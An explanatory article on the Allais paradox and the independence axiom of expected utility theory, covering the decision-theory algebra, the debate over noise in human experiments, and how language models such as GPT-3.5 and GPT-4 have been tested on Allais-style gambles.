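# The Allais paradox and the independence axiom in language models' risky choices

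## The independence axiom and the choices that break it

The Allais paradox is a set of choices between gambles in which many people choose in ways that conflict with expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. The French economist Maurice Allais published it in 1953. These choices violate the theory's independence axiom, under which someone who prefers one gamble to another should still prefer it when both are mixed in the same way with a third. Psychologists and economists have used Allais's gambles to test theories of human decision-making for decades. More recently, researchers have given the same choices to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with conflicting results. Some report no violations, others report violations like those of people, and one early line of work found violations in the opposite direction.

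### Lotteries, expected value and expected utility

In decision theory, a lottery is a list of outcomes with a stated probability for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the example of a lottery with a 50% chance of $100, a 30% chance of $300 and a 20% chance of $200. Its expected value, the average payoff weighted by probability, is $50 + $90 + $40 = $180.

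Expected utility is the same average taken over utilities instead of dollars. A utility function u assigns each outcome a number that reflects how much the agent values it, and for a lottery L that pays x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on,

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

If utility is linear in money, so that u(x) = x, expected utility equals expected value. But most people seem to value an extra dollar less the more they already have, which can be represented by a utility curve that flattens as the amount of money grows. Suppose u(x) is the square root of x. The example lottery then has an expected utility of about 13.02, the same as the utility of a sure $170 or so. An agent with this utility function would swap the lottery for a sure $175, although the lottery pays $180 on average. Choosing a smaller sure sum over a lottery with a larger average payout therefore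 does not by itself violate expected utility theory.

The scale of utility is arbitrary. Multiplying all utilities by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change any choice, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which days are warmer. Setting the utility of winning nothing to zero is therefore harmless, and it shortens some of the algebra below.

### The four axioms

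The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that the theory does not have to start from utilities. It can start from preferences between lotteries and a few conditions on them. Write L ≽ M when the agent finds L at least as good as M, and pL + (1 − p)N for a mixture, a two-stage lottery in which the agent plays L with probability p and N otherwise. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, the conditions are these:

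- **Completeness.** For any two lotteries, L ≽ M or M ≽ L (or both, in which case the agent is indifferent).
- **Transitivity.** If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- **Continuity.** If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between M and the mixture pL + (1 − p)N.
- **Independence.** For any L, M and N, and any p above 0 and up to 1, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N.

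An agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms behaves as if it had a utility function and always chose the lottery with the higher expected utility. Any agent that maximises expected utility also satisfies the axioms.

The usual argument for independence is that a choice should depend only on outcomes that differ between the options. If a biased coin lands heads with probability p, the agent gets L or M on heads, depending on which option it picked, and N on tails either way. Tails therefore gives it no reason to pick either option. The choice between the two mixtures seems to come down to the choice between L and M, so an agent who prefers L should prefer the mixture that contains it.

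The algebra has the same structure. The difference in expected utility between the two mixtures is

EU(pL + (1 − p)N) − EU(pM + (1 − p)N) = p × [EU(L) − EU(M)].

N has dropped out of the difference, and p, being positive, can shrink the difference but cannot change its sign. This leads to two testable predictions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) presents as special cases of independence. The first is that replacing N, the part both options share, should not change the choice. If it does, the result is a common-consequence effect. The second is that changing p, which scales the chances of winning in both options by the same factor, should not change the choice either. A switch in this case is a common-ratio effect.

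Independence also implies a weaker and much less controversial requirement, stochastic dominance. One lottery dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every payoff level, and a higher chance for some level. An 11% chance of $1 million dominates a 10% chance of $1 million, so an agent choosing between them should pick the 11% chance. Allais accepted stochastic dominance and a consistent ranking of lotteries as part of rationality, but not independence.

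### Allais's choices

Allais asked for two separate decisions, each between a safer option and a riskier one.

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Pair with a sure option | $1 million for certain | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Matched pair | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

People commonly take the sure million in the upper row and the 10% chance of $5 million in the lower one. In an early replication by the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in 1974, 17 of 29 subjects (59%) made these choices.

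No utility function fits those answers. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Someone who strictly prefers the sure million must have

u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0).

Subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides leaves

0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

Strictly preferring the riskier option in the matched pair means

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0),

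and subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

This is the reverse of the earlier inequality, so both cannot hold. The derivation assumes nothing about the shape of u, so no amount of ordinary risk aversion can make the two choices consistent. An expected-utility maximiser can take the sure million. With u(0) set at zero, it does so if $5 million is worth less than 1.1 times as much to it as $1 million, which is an extreme attitude to money but a possible one. Under the same condition, it should also prefer the 11% chance of $1 million to the 10% chance of $5 million.

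The shared part is easier to see if one ticket out of a hundred decides the payoff. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, lay out the problem in this way with smaller prizes; with the amounts above, their table becomes:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million for certain | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble offered against it | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
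| 11% chance of $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| 10% chance of $5 million | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Within each decision, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under both options. Without those tickets, the two decisions are identical. In each, the agent chooses between $1 million on all eleven remaining tickets and $5 million on ten of them with nothing on the other. In the notation of the axiom, p is 0.11, L is a sure $1 million, M is a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million, and N pays $1 million for certain in one decision and nothing in the other.

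The statistician Leonard Savage, who built his own version of expected utility theory, gave the name "sure-thing principle" to the rule that such shared columns are irrelevant. When the probabilities are known, it is equivalent to independence. Allais put his choices to Savage and others at a meeting in Paris in 1952, and Savage gave the common answers. According to Pawitan and Lee, so did the future Nobel laureates Paul Samuelson, Milton Friedman and Kenneth Arrow. Savage later decided he had made a mistake and changed his answer to the matched pair. Pawitan and Lee ask why he changed that answer and not the other, since the principle requires only that the two agree. Philosophers still dispute whether he needed to change either.

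### The pairs that most model tests reuse

In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) gave people hypothetical choices between lotteries. Most tests of language models reuse two of those problems, one for each of Allais's effects. The table gives the two problems in dollars, with the human results, as restated in *Decision-Making Paradoxes in Humans vs Machines* (Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz, 2024). The expected values are calculated from the payoffs.

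| | Riskier option | Safer option | Expected values | People taking the riskier option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common consequence, with a sure option | 33% chance of $2,500, 66% chance of $2,400, 1% chance of nothing | $2,400 for certain | $2,409 and $2,400 | 18% |
| Common consequence, matched pair | 33% chance of $2,500 | 34% chance of $2,400 | $825 and $816 | 83% |
| Common ratio, with a sure option | 80% chance of $4,000 | $3,000 for certain | $3,200 and $3,000 | 20% |
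| Common ratio, matched pair | 20% chance of $4,000 | 25% chance of $3,000 | $800 and $750 | 65% |

In the common-consequence problem both options start with the same 66% chance of $2,400. (A sure $2,400 is a 66% chance of $2,400 plus a 34% chance of $2,400.) The matched pair removes this shared chance and puts nothing in its place. With u(0) at zero, the riskier option beats the safer one in expected utility by

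0.33u($2,500) − 0.34u($2,400)

in both versions. The shared outcome appears nowhere in the expression, so an agent who likes the gamble in one version should like it in the other.

The common-ratio problem instead divides both chances of winning by four: 80% becomes 20%, and certainty becomes 25%. It is as if someone announced that there was a 75% chance of the whole game being called off, with no prize, before the chosen lottery was played. If r is the common factor, the advantage of the riskier option is

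r × [0.8u($4,000) − u($3,000)],

and r cannot change its sign. Yet the share of people who took the riskier option went from 20% to 65%.

Percentages like these describe a group, whereas a violation depends on one respondent's answers to both questions. Researchers still disagree about how much of the switching seen in people reflects settled preferences.

### Four ways to answer a pair

A respondent who faces one of these problems makes two decisions, which gives four possible patterns.

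| With a sure option | In the matched pair | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | consistent with expected utility |
| risky | risky | consistent with expected utility |
| safe | risky | usual violation |
| risky | safe | reverse violation |

An expected-utility maximiser cannot commit the reverse violation either, because it requires the same two inequalities with both signs flipped. This violation is rarer in people and harder to explain by a preference for sure things, which would push the answers the other way. The only exception to the table is an exact tie, where an indifferent agent can pick either option each time, so a switch is not evidence of a violation.

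A rational agent can show either consistent pattern, depending on its utility function. An agent whose utility is the square root of money answers safe and safe to both of Kahneman and Tversky's problems. It values a 33% chance of $2,500 at 16.50 and a 34% chance of $2,400 at 16.66, and it values an 80% chance of $4,000 at 50.6 and a sure $3,000 at 54.8. The same agent answers risky and risky to Allais's original problem, because the larger prize is five times the smaller one and taking square roots does not reduce that difference enough to make the safe option better.

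An agent that maximises expected value never violates independence, because expected value is expected utility with u(x) = x. In the table of expected values, the riskier option of the common-consequence problem leads by $9 whether or not the pair includes a sure option. In the common-ratio problem, its lead falls from $200 to $50, exactly a quarter. The riskier option has the higher expected value in all four rows and in both of Allais's own decisions, so the agent will choose it every time, without needing any attitude to risk. A pair of consistent answers to these problems is therefore weak evidence of what the respondent prefers, unless the experimenter can rule out that it was only calculating expected values.

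### Two explanations of the usual violation

One family of explanations gives up the assumption that a 10% chance counts for exactly 10% when someone evaluates a lottery. In rank-dependent utility, a model that the economist John Quiggin proposed in 1982, the agent starts from the worst outcome and adds the gain in utility from each step up to a better one. It weights each step by w(P), where P is the probability of doing at least that well and w is a curve that rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. In Allais's problem the sure million scores u(1). The gamble against it offers a 99% chance of at least $1 million and a 10% chance of the further step to $5 million, so it scores u(1)w(0.99) + [u(5) − u(1)]w(0.10). The options in the matched pair score u(1)w(0.11) and u(5)w(0.10). From these four scores the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry on descriptive decision theory, derives the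 condition for the usual violation:

w(1) − w(0.99) > w(0.11) − w(0.10).

The last percentage point before certainty has to weigh more than the point between 10% and 11%. The simple curve w(p) = p² meets this condition. If utility is the square root of the payoff in millions, the sure million scores 1 and the gamble 0.992, so the agent takes the sure million. In the matched pair, the agent switches to the riskier option, which scores 0.022 against 0.012.

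The common-ratio problem requires the curve to meet a different condition, that w(0.20)/w(0.25) be larger than w(0.80)/w(1). Going from a 25% to a 20% chance must feel like a smaller proportional loss than going from certainty to 80%. Squaring the probabilities fails this condition because both ratios equal 0.64, but a curve that falls steeply just below certainty and is flatter further down can satisfy both conditions. Prospect theory, the alternative that Kahneman and Tversky proposed, combines probability weighting with a value function, which Tversky and Kahneman (1992) describe as concave for gains, convex for losses and steeper for losses than for gains. Only the part for gains matters in the problems above, because nobody can lose money in them.

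Anticipated disappointment changes the value of the outcomes rather than the weight given to their probabilities. Winning nothing may be worse after turning down a sure prize, because it brings regret, and someone who foresees that regret can count it as part of the outcome. Suppose that an agent values money linearly and that this regret feels like losing a further d dollars. When the alternative is a sure $3,000, an 80% chance of $4,000 is worth $3,200 − 0.2d, so the agent refuses it if d exceeds $1,000. In the common-consequence problem, the gamble is worth $2,409 − 0.01d, so the agent prefers the sure $2,400 if d exceeds $900. If the matched pairs, which contain no sure prize, bring no such regret, the agent follows expected value there and takes the riskier option, so any d above $1,000 reproduces the usual violation in both problems.

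Such an agent may not break the axiom at all. If "nothing, with regret" is a different outcome from "nothing", then the two decisions no longer share the same prizes, and the direct conflict with expected utility disappears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the worry that a theory that lets outcomes be divided up freely may forbid nothing.

In 1982 the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published a formal theory of regret, in which an agent compares what it gets with what the other option would have paid in the same circumstances. The theory predicts both of Allais's effects if the two lotteries are settled by separate draws, but it keeps the sure-thing principle. If a single ticket settles both options, as in the table of a hundred tickets, the tickets that pay the same under both options cause no regret and cancel out, so the agent should not switch. The theory can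 therefore predict different choices for two wordings that give identical probabilities.

### The certainty effect and the violation

The certainty effect is Kahneman and Tversky's name for people's tendency to overweight outcomes that are certain relative to outcomes that are merely probable. In the table of a hundred tickets, it would show up on ticket 1. Adding a $1 million prize to that ticket turns a bet that already pays $1 million on every other ticket into a sure thing. The same addition to a bet that pays only on tickets 2 to 11 raises the chance of winning from 10% to 11%, which hardly anyone would get excited about. Pawitan and Lee emphasize this contrast and argue that people's choices change abruptly when a small change in a gamble creates certainty.

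The certainty effect is a proposed cause of independence violations, and either can occur without the other. Choosing the sure $3,000 is not by itself evidence of a certainty effect, since an agent with square-root utility would choose it too and still obey the axiom. A violation also doesn't require a certain outcome, because independence covers pairs in which every option is a gamble. If someone's choice changed when chances of 72% and 90% fell to 20% and 25%, that would be a common-ratio effect without a sure option. Even when there is a sure option, people may choose it for a reason other than its certainty. The sure million is the only one of Allais's four options that cannot pay nothing, so his problem does not separate a preference for certainty from a fear of getting nothing.

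For that reason, "usual violation" and "reverse violation" are the safer terms for a pattern of answers, whether a person or a model gives them. They describe which options the respondent chose without implying why.

### Terms for language models

Developers first train a language model on large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. Instruction tuning then trains it to follow instructions, often using human feedback on its answers. Developers train a reasoning model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, while a conversational model answers without that stage. The distinction is in their training, since either kind may do arithmetic in its reply.

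Sampling temperature controls how random a model's output is. Nobandegani and colleagues report that the temperature of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, ranges from 0 to 2, and that output becomes more deterministic as it approaches 0. They used 0, as earlier experimenters had done. At higher temperatures, a model can choose the sure $3,000 in one run and the gamble in the next, even when the question is identical.

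## How random choice can look like a violation

Someone whose answers to the same question vary will sometimes seem to violate the independence axiom, even if they have a fixed utility function that obeys it. In the common-ratio problem, this noise can also produce far more violations in the usual direction than in the reverse, and so look like a preference for certainty. A difference in how often respondents choose the risky option in two matched problems is therefore not enough to establish a violation.

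### A noisy chooser that obeys the axiom

Suppose a chooser works out both expected utilities correctly, but random error enters when it compares them. Let Δ be the expected utility of the risky option minus that of the safe one. Under logistic noise, a common assumption, the chance of taking the risky option is

Pr(risky) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λΔ)),

where λ is a positive number that measures how closely choices follow Δ. When the options are equally good, the chance is 50%. The odds of risky against safe are e^(λΔ).

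If this chooser faces Kahneman and Tversky's common-ratio problem and takes the 80% chance of $4,000 over the sure $3,000 in 20% of trials, the odds are 1 to 4 and λΔ is about −1.39. In the matched pair, Δ is a quarter as large, so λΔ is about −0.35. The odds rise to about 1 to 1.41, so the chooser takes the riskier option in about 41% of trials. Its utility function hasn't changed, but errors of the same size reverse a small difference more often than a large one.

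If the two answers are independent, multiplying their shares gives the frequency of each pattern. The table also includes a chooser with the opposite preference and one that flips a coin.

| Pattern (with a sure option, then in the matched pair) | Leans safe: 20% risky, then 41% | Leans risky: 80% risky, then 59% | Coin flip: 50% risky, then 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe, safe | 47% | 8% | 25% |
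| risky, risky | 8% | 47% | 25% |
| safe, risky (usual violation) | 33% | 12% | 25% |
| risky, safe (reverse violation) | 12% | 33% | 25% |

The chooser that leans safe commits nearly three usual violations for every reverse one. This imbalance gives no information beyond the comparison of shares, because the usual rate minus the reverse rate always equals the rise in the risky share (here 21 percentage points). The chooser that leans risky commits more reverse violations than usual ones. A respondent that mostly follows expected value but sometimes makes mistakes would therefore produce mainly reverse violations in this problem.

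This kind of noise can raise the risky share from 20% towards 50% but never past it, because Δ shrinks without changing sign. A single chooser of this type could not produce the rise from 20% to 65% seen among Kahneman and Tversky's subjects.

In the common-consequence problem, by contrast, Δ is the same in both versions. With the same noise, the chooser takes the risky option 20% of the time in each, and usual and reverse violations each appear in 16% of pairs. The total violation rate is therefore 32%, even though the chooser's preferences satisfy the axiom. A total rate, such as the 36% for four language models in a test battery described later, is hard to interpret without knowing the direction of the switches.

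Noise can also enter through the utilities. In a 2006 model by the economists Gul and Pesendorfer, the chooser draws a utility function at random for each decision and then maximises expected utility exactly. Each possible utility function favours the same option, risky or safe, in both problems, so the risky share is the same in both. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, consider this the better random version of expected utility theory because adding error to expected utilities can make someone choose a dominated lottery, while random utilities cannot. On their view, a gap between the two shares does count against the theory. Whether it does for a given respondent depends on the source of the noise, which cannot be identified from the shares alone.

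### The dispute over the human evidence

The economist Graham Loomes warned in 2005 that a significant difference between the two shares may reflect the assumed model of noise rather than a failure of expected utility. The case for the common-ratio effect rests largely on such comparisons.

Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, reanalysed 143 experimental designs from 39 articles, with 14,909 pairs of answers. Usual violations outnumbered reverse ones in 112 designs (78%), which economists quote as the rate of agreement with the effect, but this count ignores the size of the imbalance. Blavatskyy and colleagues also tested whether one switch was significantly more frequent than the other, and found the usual effect in 85 designs (59.4%), no effect in 43 (30.1%) and the reverse effect in 15 (10.5%). In their earlier reanalysis of 81 common-consequence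 designs, the figures were 46.9%, 33.3% and 19.8%. Loomes's objection still applies to the significant results, because noisy expected-utility choosers can also switch more often in one direction.

The rate of violations depends heavily on the payoffs and wording. Blavatskyy and colleagues estimate that presenting the options as simple probabilities, rather than as compound lotteries or frequencies, raises the rate of usual violations by about 21 percentage points. Each cut of 0.1 in the common ratio raises it by about 5 points, and large hypothetical prizes also raise it. In one experiment in their data, 93 subjects chose between a sure prize and a 75% chance of $40, and then between the same prizes with both probabilities divided by three. There were 14 usual violations and 6 reverse ones when the sure prize was about $35, but 5 usual and 31 reverse when it was about $15.

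Noise could account for much of that second result. With the $15 prize, 91% of subjects took the gamble when the alternative was certain. If the group behaved like one chooser with logistic noise, cutting the chances to a third would lower that share to about 69%. The actual share was 63%.

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid the problem by asking for amounts instead of choices. With the prizes used here, their method would first ask what sure amount is as good as an 80% chance of $4,000. It would then ask what prize would make a 25% chance of winning it as good as a 20% chance of $4,000. Without noise, an expected-utility maximiser names the same amount both times, which is $2,560 for the agent with square-root utility. Someone with a real common-ratio preference names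 a larger amount the second time. If noise is equally likely to push either answer above the other, expected-utility maximisers should name a larger second amount in half of all cases, so a share clearly above half would indicate a common-ratio preference.

In an online experiment with 900 participants, McGranaghan and colleagues found no systematic preference of this kind. They then gave the same participants ordinary choice pairs and showed that noise could produce the common-ratio effect even in people whose valuations showed no such preference.

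Valuations need their own assumptions about noise. In the online appendix to that article, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2022) show that comparing average valuations can mislead when utility is curved. Suppose the agent with square-root utility makes an error of 3 units of utility, up or down with equal chance. Its two possible valuations of the 80% gamble average about $2,569. In the matched question, the agent has only a 25% chance of winning the amount, so the amount's utility has to change four times as much to offset the same error, and the valuations average about $2,704. The average rises even though the agent obeys expected utility and its second valuation is higher than its first in only half of all cases.

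Echenique and Tserenjigmid extend this criticism in their April 2026 reply. They prove that an expected-utility chooser with suitable utility curvature and symmetric noise could produce any pair of positive average valuations. Checking which amount is larger is safer, but it can also fail if the errors in the two answers are related in certain ways. Shubatt and Yang's *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity* (2026) raises the related concern that the difficulty of comparing a lottery with a price produces systematic errors in valuations.

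Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend returning to choices with a stricter criterion, the strong test. It counts a violation only when the majority choice changes, for instance from the safe option in one problem to the risky one in the other. They prove that an expected-utility chooser passes this test under a wide range of noise models, including the logistic one. By this standard, 41% of the 143 designs in the reanalysis show the usual effect and 7% show the reverse. In the data of McGranaghan and colleagues, the usual effect and the reverse each occur in 10%.

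The low rate may partly reflect the payoffs. Echenique and Tserenjigmid calculated what someone with prospect-theory preferences would choose, without random error, for 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. Only 383 (10.5%) produced the usual violation. In all 383, the sure amount was between 0.8 and 1.2 times the expected value of the gamble. Outside that range, one option was usually so much better that distorted probabilities could not change the choice.

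In a group of people, the majority choice can also switch even though nobody's preference does. In one example from the appendix, half the group prefers the safe option but chooses at random in the matched pair, and the other half prefers the risky option but chooses at random when there is a sure option. If they otherwise make no errors, 75% of the group picks the safe option when it is sure and 25% picks it in the matched pair. This example requires noise to affect the two halves in different problems. If everyone has to be at least as noisy in the matched pair as in the problem with the sure option, the share choosing the safe option can still fall from two thirds to one third. Kahneman and Tversky's fall from 80% to 35% is slightly too large to fit that restriction, because at least 40% would still pick the safe option.

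Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that such flexible noise makes expected utility almost impossible to reject. In simulations of a prospect-theory chooser, the criterion that allows all these mixtures rejected expected utility in 3 of 10,000 cases, while the strong test rejected it in 9,727. Their objection about statistical power is fair, but it doesn't show that most members of a mixed group share a preference.

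Asking the same person a question repeatedly addresses that problem more directly. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, asked 115 students each question 11 times, mixing in other questions and balancing the options' positions on the screen. For the pairs that tested the two effects, the students gave the same answer all 11 times in only 42% of cases. The experimenters also recorded response times, because people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. They inferred that a student preferred an option only if, for every time limit, the student had chosen it within that limit at least as often as the alternative. Noise with an average of zero, whatever its distribution, cannot explain a preference inferred this way.

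Among students whose preferences the method could identify in both matched problems, 9% to 14% preferred the risky option when the alternative was certain, and 52% to 65% preferred it in the matched pair, across three common-ratio problems. The common-consequence effect was smaller. The share preferring the risky option rose from 37% to 52% in one problem and from 34% to 53% in another, and a third problem showed no effect. This is stronger evidence than a count of designs because the same people answered the same questions many times.

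More recent valuation data also suggest a middle position. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) collected valuations from 2,102 participants over 20 combinations of probabilities. They found both of Allais's effects near the classic problems. But the common-ratio preference disappeared at the two largest common ratios, and they found a pronounced reverse common-consequence effect across much of the range. Researchers now disagree about where the violations occur as much as about whether they exist.

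### Independence beside the other axioms

A test built from Allais pairs usually assumes that respondents have a consistent ranking and respect stochastic dominance. *Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025) tested these assumptions along with independence. Each subject divided a budget among three assets 50 times, with prices that changed each time. Each asset paid only in one of three equally likely states.

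The experimenters measured inconsistency by how far they had to shrink the budgets before a subject's choices fitted a given theory. A score of 1 means a perfect fit, and 0.95 means that the budgets must shrink by 5%. At a threshold of 0.95, 63.1% of subjects made choices that fitted some stable ranking, 28.0% also respected stochastic dominance, and 16.1% fitted expected utility. For 85.1% of subjects, requiring a stable ranking and dominance lowered the score from 1 by more than adding expected utility lowered it further.

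These results are compatible with a switch on Allais's problems. Allais designed those problems to strain independence, while budget choices over many prices may rarely do so. But the results do affect what an experimenter can infer from a switch. If a respondent often picks dominated lotteries or contradicts its own ranking, a failure of independence may only reflect general inconsistency. An experimenter can quickly check a language model for such inconsistency with a few questions that include a plainly dominated option.

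### What a sound test on a language model needs

An experimenter can ask a language model the same question hundreds of times, in separate conversations with no memory of earlier answers, so it is practical to apply the majority criterion to a single respondent. The number of samples matters most when the share of risky choices is close to half. If the true share is 41%, 100 answers will usually give an estimate between 32% and 51%, which leaves the majority uncertain. With 400 answers, the range is about 37% to 46%.

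Both answers have to come from the same model, with the same instructions and settings. Pooling several models, or prompts that assign different personas, recreates the mixed group, in which the majority choice can switch between questions even though no member's preference does. Changing the settings between questions can also look like a violation. When a model answers with a single token, it divides each candidate token's numerical score by the temperature and converts the results into probabilities, using the logistic formula when there are two candidates. If a model picks the gamble 20% of the time at temperature 1, it picks it 33% of the time at temperature 2 on the same question.

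Experimenters also need to run each problem with the options in both orders and report the shares for each order, because a preference for whichever option comes first is a systematic error. Suppose the noisy chooser from the first example also adds 0.5 to the score of the option listed first. When the gamble is listed first, the chooser's log-odds for the risky option are −0.89 when the alternative is certain and +0.15 in the matched pair. The risky share is then 29% in one problem and 54% in the other, so the majority choice switches even though the chooser's utilities obey the axiom. When the gamble is listed second, both log-odds are negative and the switch disappears.

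They should also report usual and reverse violations separately, and use several sets of payoffs. Some sets should have options with close expected values, since a large difference can hide a real effect, and in others the safe option should have the higher expected value. Changing one amount can change which direction of switching is more common, as the $35 and $15 prizes show, so a result from a single published problem may not hold with different payoffs.

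Setting the temperature to 0 solves only part of this. The model then always picks the token with the highest score, so for one-token answers a 20% share and a 41% share both become "safe" every time. Random sampling can no longer produce a switch, and a single answer shows which option has the majority. But the model still leans towards the first option. In the example with the gamble listed first, temperature 0 turns the shares of 29% and 54% into the usual violation on every run. Labels and wording can bias answers in the same way, and repeating the prompt would not reveal it.

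A temperature of 0 also hides how close the decision was, since the output is the same whether the model would choose an option in 51% or 99% of sampled replies. A hundred identical replies at this setting are therefore closer to one observation than to a hundred. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the setting selects a single line of reasoning, which may reach a different conclusion from most sampled lines. Replies can still vary between runs on a commercial service, because small numerical differences can tip a near-tie.

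## GPT-3 and GPT-3.5: a violation in the opposite direction

*A Simple Test of Expected Utility Theory with GPT*, a workshop paper from the 2023 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, reports one of the early Allais tests on a language model, text-davinci-003. OpenAI trained this model to follow instructions. It belongs to the GPT-3.5 generation, which came between GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, and GPT-4. According to the abstract, text-davinci-003 violated the independence axiom, as people do, but in the opposite direction.

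The abstract omits the payoffs, the prompt, the temperature, the number of samples, the share of each choice and the model's answers. Its description fits only one of the four possible answer patterns, in which the model picks the risky option over a certain one but the safe option in the matched pair. (If the claim rests on shares rather than majority choices, it may mean only that the model took the risky option less often in the matched pair.) The abstract also says that people are "more risk-seeking in the event of an opportunity gain", while GPT shows more risk aversion, but it doesn't define "opportunity gain". If the phrase means adding the shared chance of $1 million, the sentence has the human pattern backwards, since people become more cautious when they have that chance. The sentence fits the usual violation only if it describes the matched pair.

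OpenAI no longer offers text-davinci-003. Nobandegani and colleagues gave GPT-4 both forms of the Allais problem and found no violation. Researchers have also used text-davinci models to study how instruction tuning affects risky choices.

### What the reverse pattern involves

With Allais's own amounts, the gamble offered against the sure $1 million is worth $1.39 million on average. In the matched pair, the 10% chance of $5 million is worth $500,000 and the 11% chance of $1 million is worth $110,000. The riskier option is therefore worth $390,000 more on average in both decisions. The safer option raises the chance of winning something by one percentage point, from 99% to 100% in the first decision and from 10% to 11% in the second. Someone who commits the reverse violation gives up $390,000 of expected value to raise the chance from 10% to 11%, but not to make winning certain.

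A certainty effect cannot explain this pattern. It would make the sure million more attractive, but the model turned that option down, and it would not affect the matched pair, where neither option is certain. Anticipated regret cannot explain the pattern either, for the same reason. The model may still have had some preference for certainty, but something else must have outweighed it.

Rank-dependent utility can describe the reverse violation if the inequality for the usual one runs the other way:

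w(0.11) − w(0.10) > w(1) − w(0.99).

The curve w(p) = √p meets this condition, since the left side is about 0.0154 and the right side about 0.0050. But with this curve and Allais's amounts, an agent gives both answers only if it values $5 million between 1.6% and 4.9% more than $1 million. That range is very narrow, and it would be strange to value an extra $4 million so little.

The payoffs determine which of the two answers looks odd, as an informal experiment on GPT-3 illustrates. In *Risk aversion and GPT-3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, casualphysicsenjoyer (2022) offered the model a 50% chance of x dollars or a sure payment of half of x, less a discount, and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer. GPT-3 gave the sure payment the higher probability at discounts of up to 80%, where the choice was between $10 for certain and a 50% chance of $100. The post doesn't name the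 version of GPT-3, and the experiment doesn't test independence because it has no matched pair of choices.

An expected-utility maximiser could be this cautious. If u(x) = x^0.3, a sure $10 has a utility of 1.995, slightly more than the expected utility of a 50% chance of $100, which is 1.991. The same agent would take the riskier option in both of Allais's decisions, because $5 million has 1.62 times the utility of $1 million. In Kahneman and Tversky's common-consequence problem, where the prizes are $2,500 and $2,400, it would take the safer option both times.

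The post doesn't establish that text-davinci-003 had similar preferences. If it did, the strange answer with Allais's amounts would be the safe option in the matched pair, while with Kahneman and Tversky's amounts it would be the gamble over the sure $2,400. Explaining the reverse violation therefore requires knowing the payoffs, which the abstract doesn't give.

### Order, misread probabilities and chance

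Option order could explain the reverse violation only under some layouts. Harman (2015), writing about people, presents the Allais problem with prizes of 1,000 and 5,000 and lists the safer option first in both pairs. Under that layout, a model that always picks the first option makes the safer choice twice, and one that always picks the last makes the riskier choice twice, so neither produces the reverse violation.

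A weaker bias towards one position doesn't produce a switch either, if it is equally strong in both questions. In the common-consequence problem, the difference in expected utility between the two options is the same in both questions, so a constant bias shifts both answers by the same amount. The order of the options could produce the reverse violation if the gamble came first in one question and second in the other. The bias could also change with the wording.

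Another LessWrong post, *An unexpected GPT-3 decision in a simple gamble*, shows that a strong preference in these models can be hard to interpret. The earlier model text-davinci-002 put more than 90% of its probability on an option that raised a chance of winning from 5% to 10%, at seemingly every stake. Rewording the question made little difference. The post suggests only that the model may not have understood the word "improvement". The favoured option was also the last one and had the label J, so a bias towards that letter or position would give the same result unless the experimenter also swapped the options.

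The model may also have misread the probabilities or ignored some of them. Several crude rules for answering the Allais problem don't require calculating expected utility, and most of them give consistent answers.

| Rule | With a sure option | In the matched pair |
|---|---|---|
| Take the largest possible prize | risky | risky |
| Take the best chance of winning something | safe | safe |
| Take the best chance of winning something, but treat 99% as certain and break ties by the larger prize | risky | safe |

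The last rule, which treats 99% and 100% as equal but 10% and 11% as different, produces the reverse violation. A respondent that compares chances proportionally could easily ignore the difference between 99% and 100%, because 100% is only about a hundredth larger than 99%, while 11% is a tenth larger than 10%.

An experimenter can test for this rule by raising the chance of winning nothing. For example, the gamble could offer a 10% chance of $5 million, an 80% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of nothing. The matched pair would then be a 20% chance of $1 million against a 10% chance of $5 million. A model that follows the rule should now take the sure million, because it can no longer treat the gamble as certain to win, and the reverse violation should disappear.

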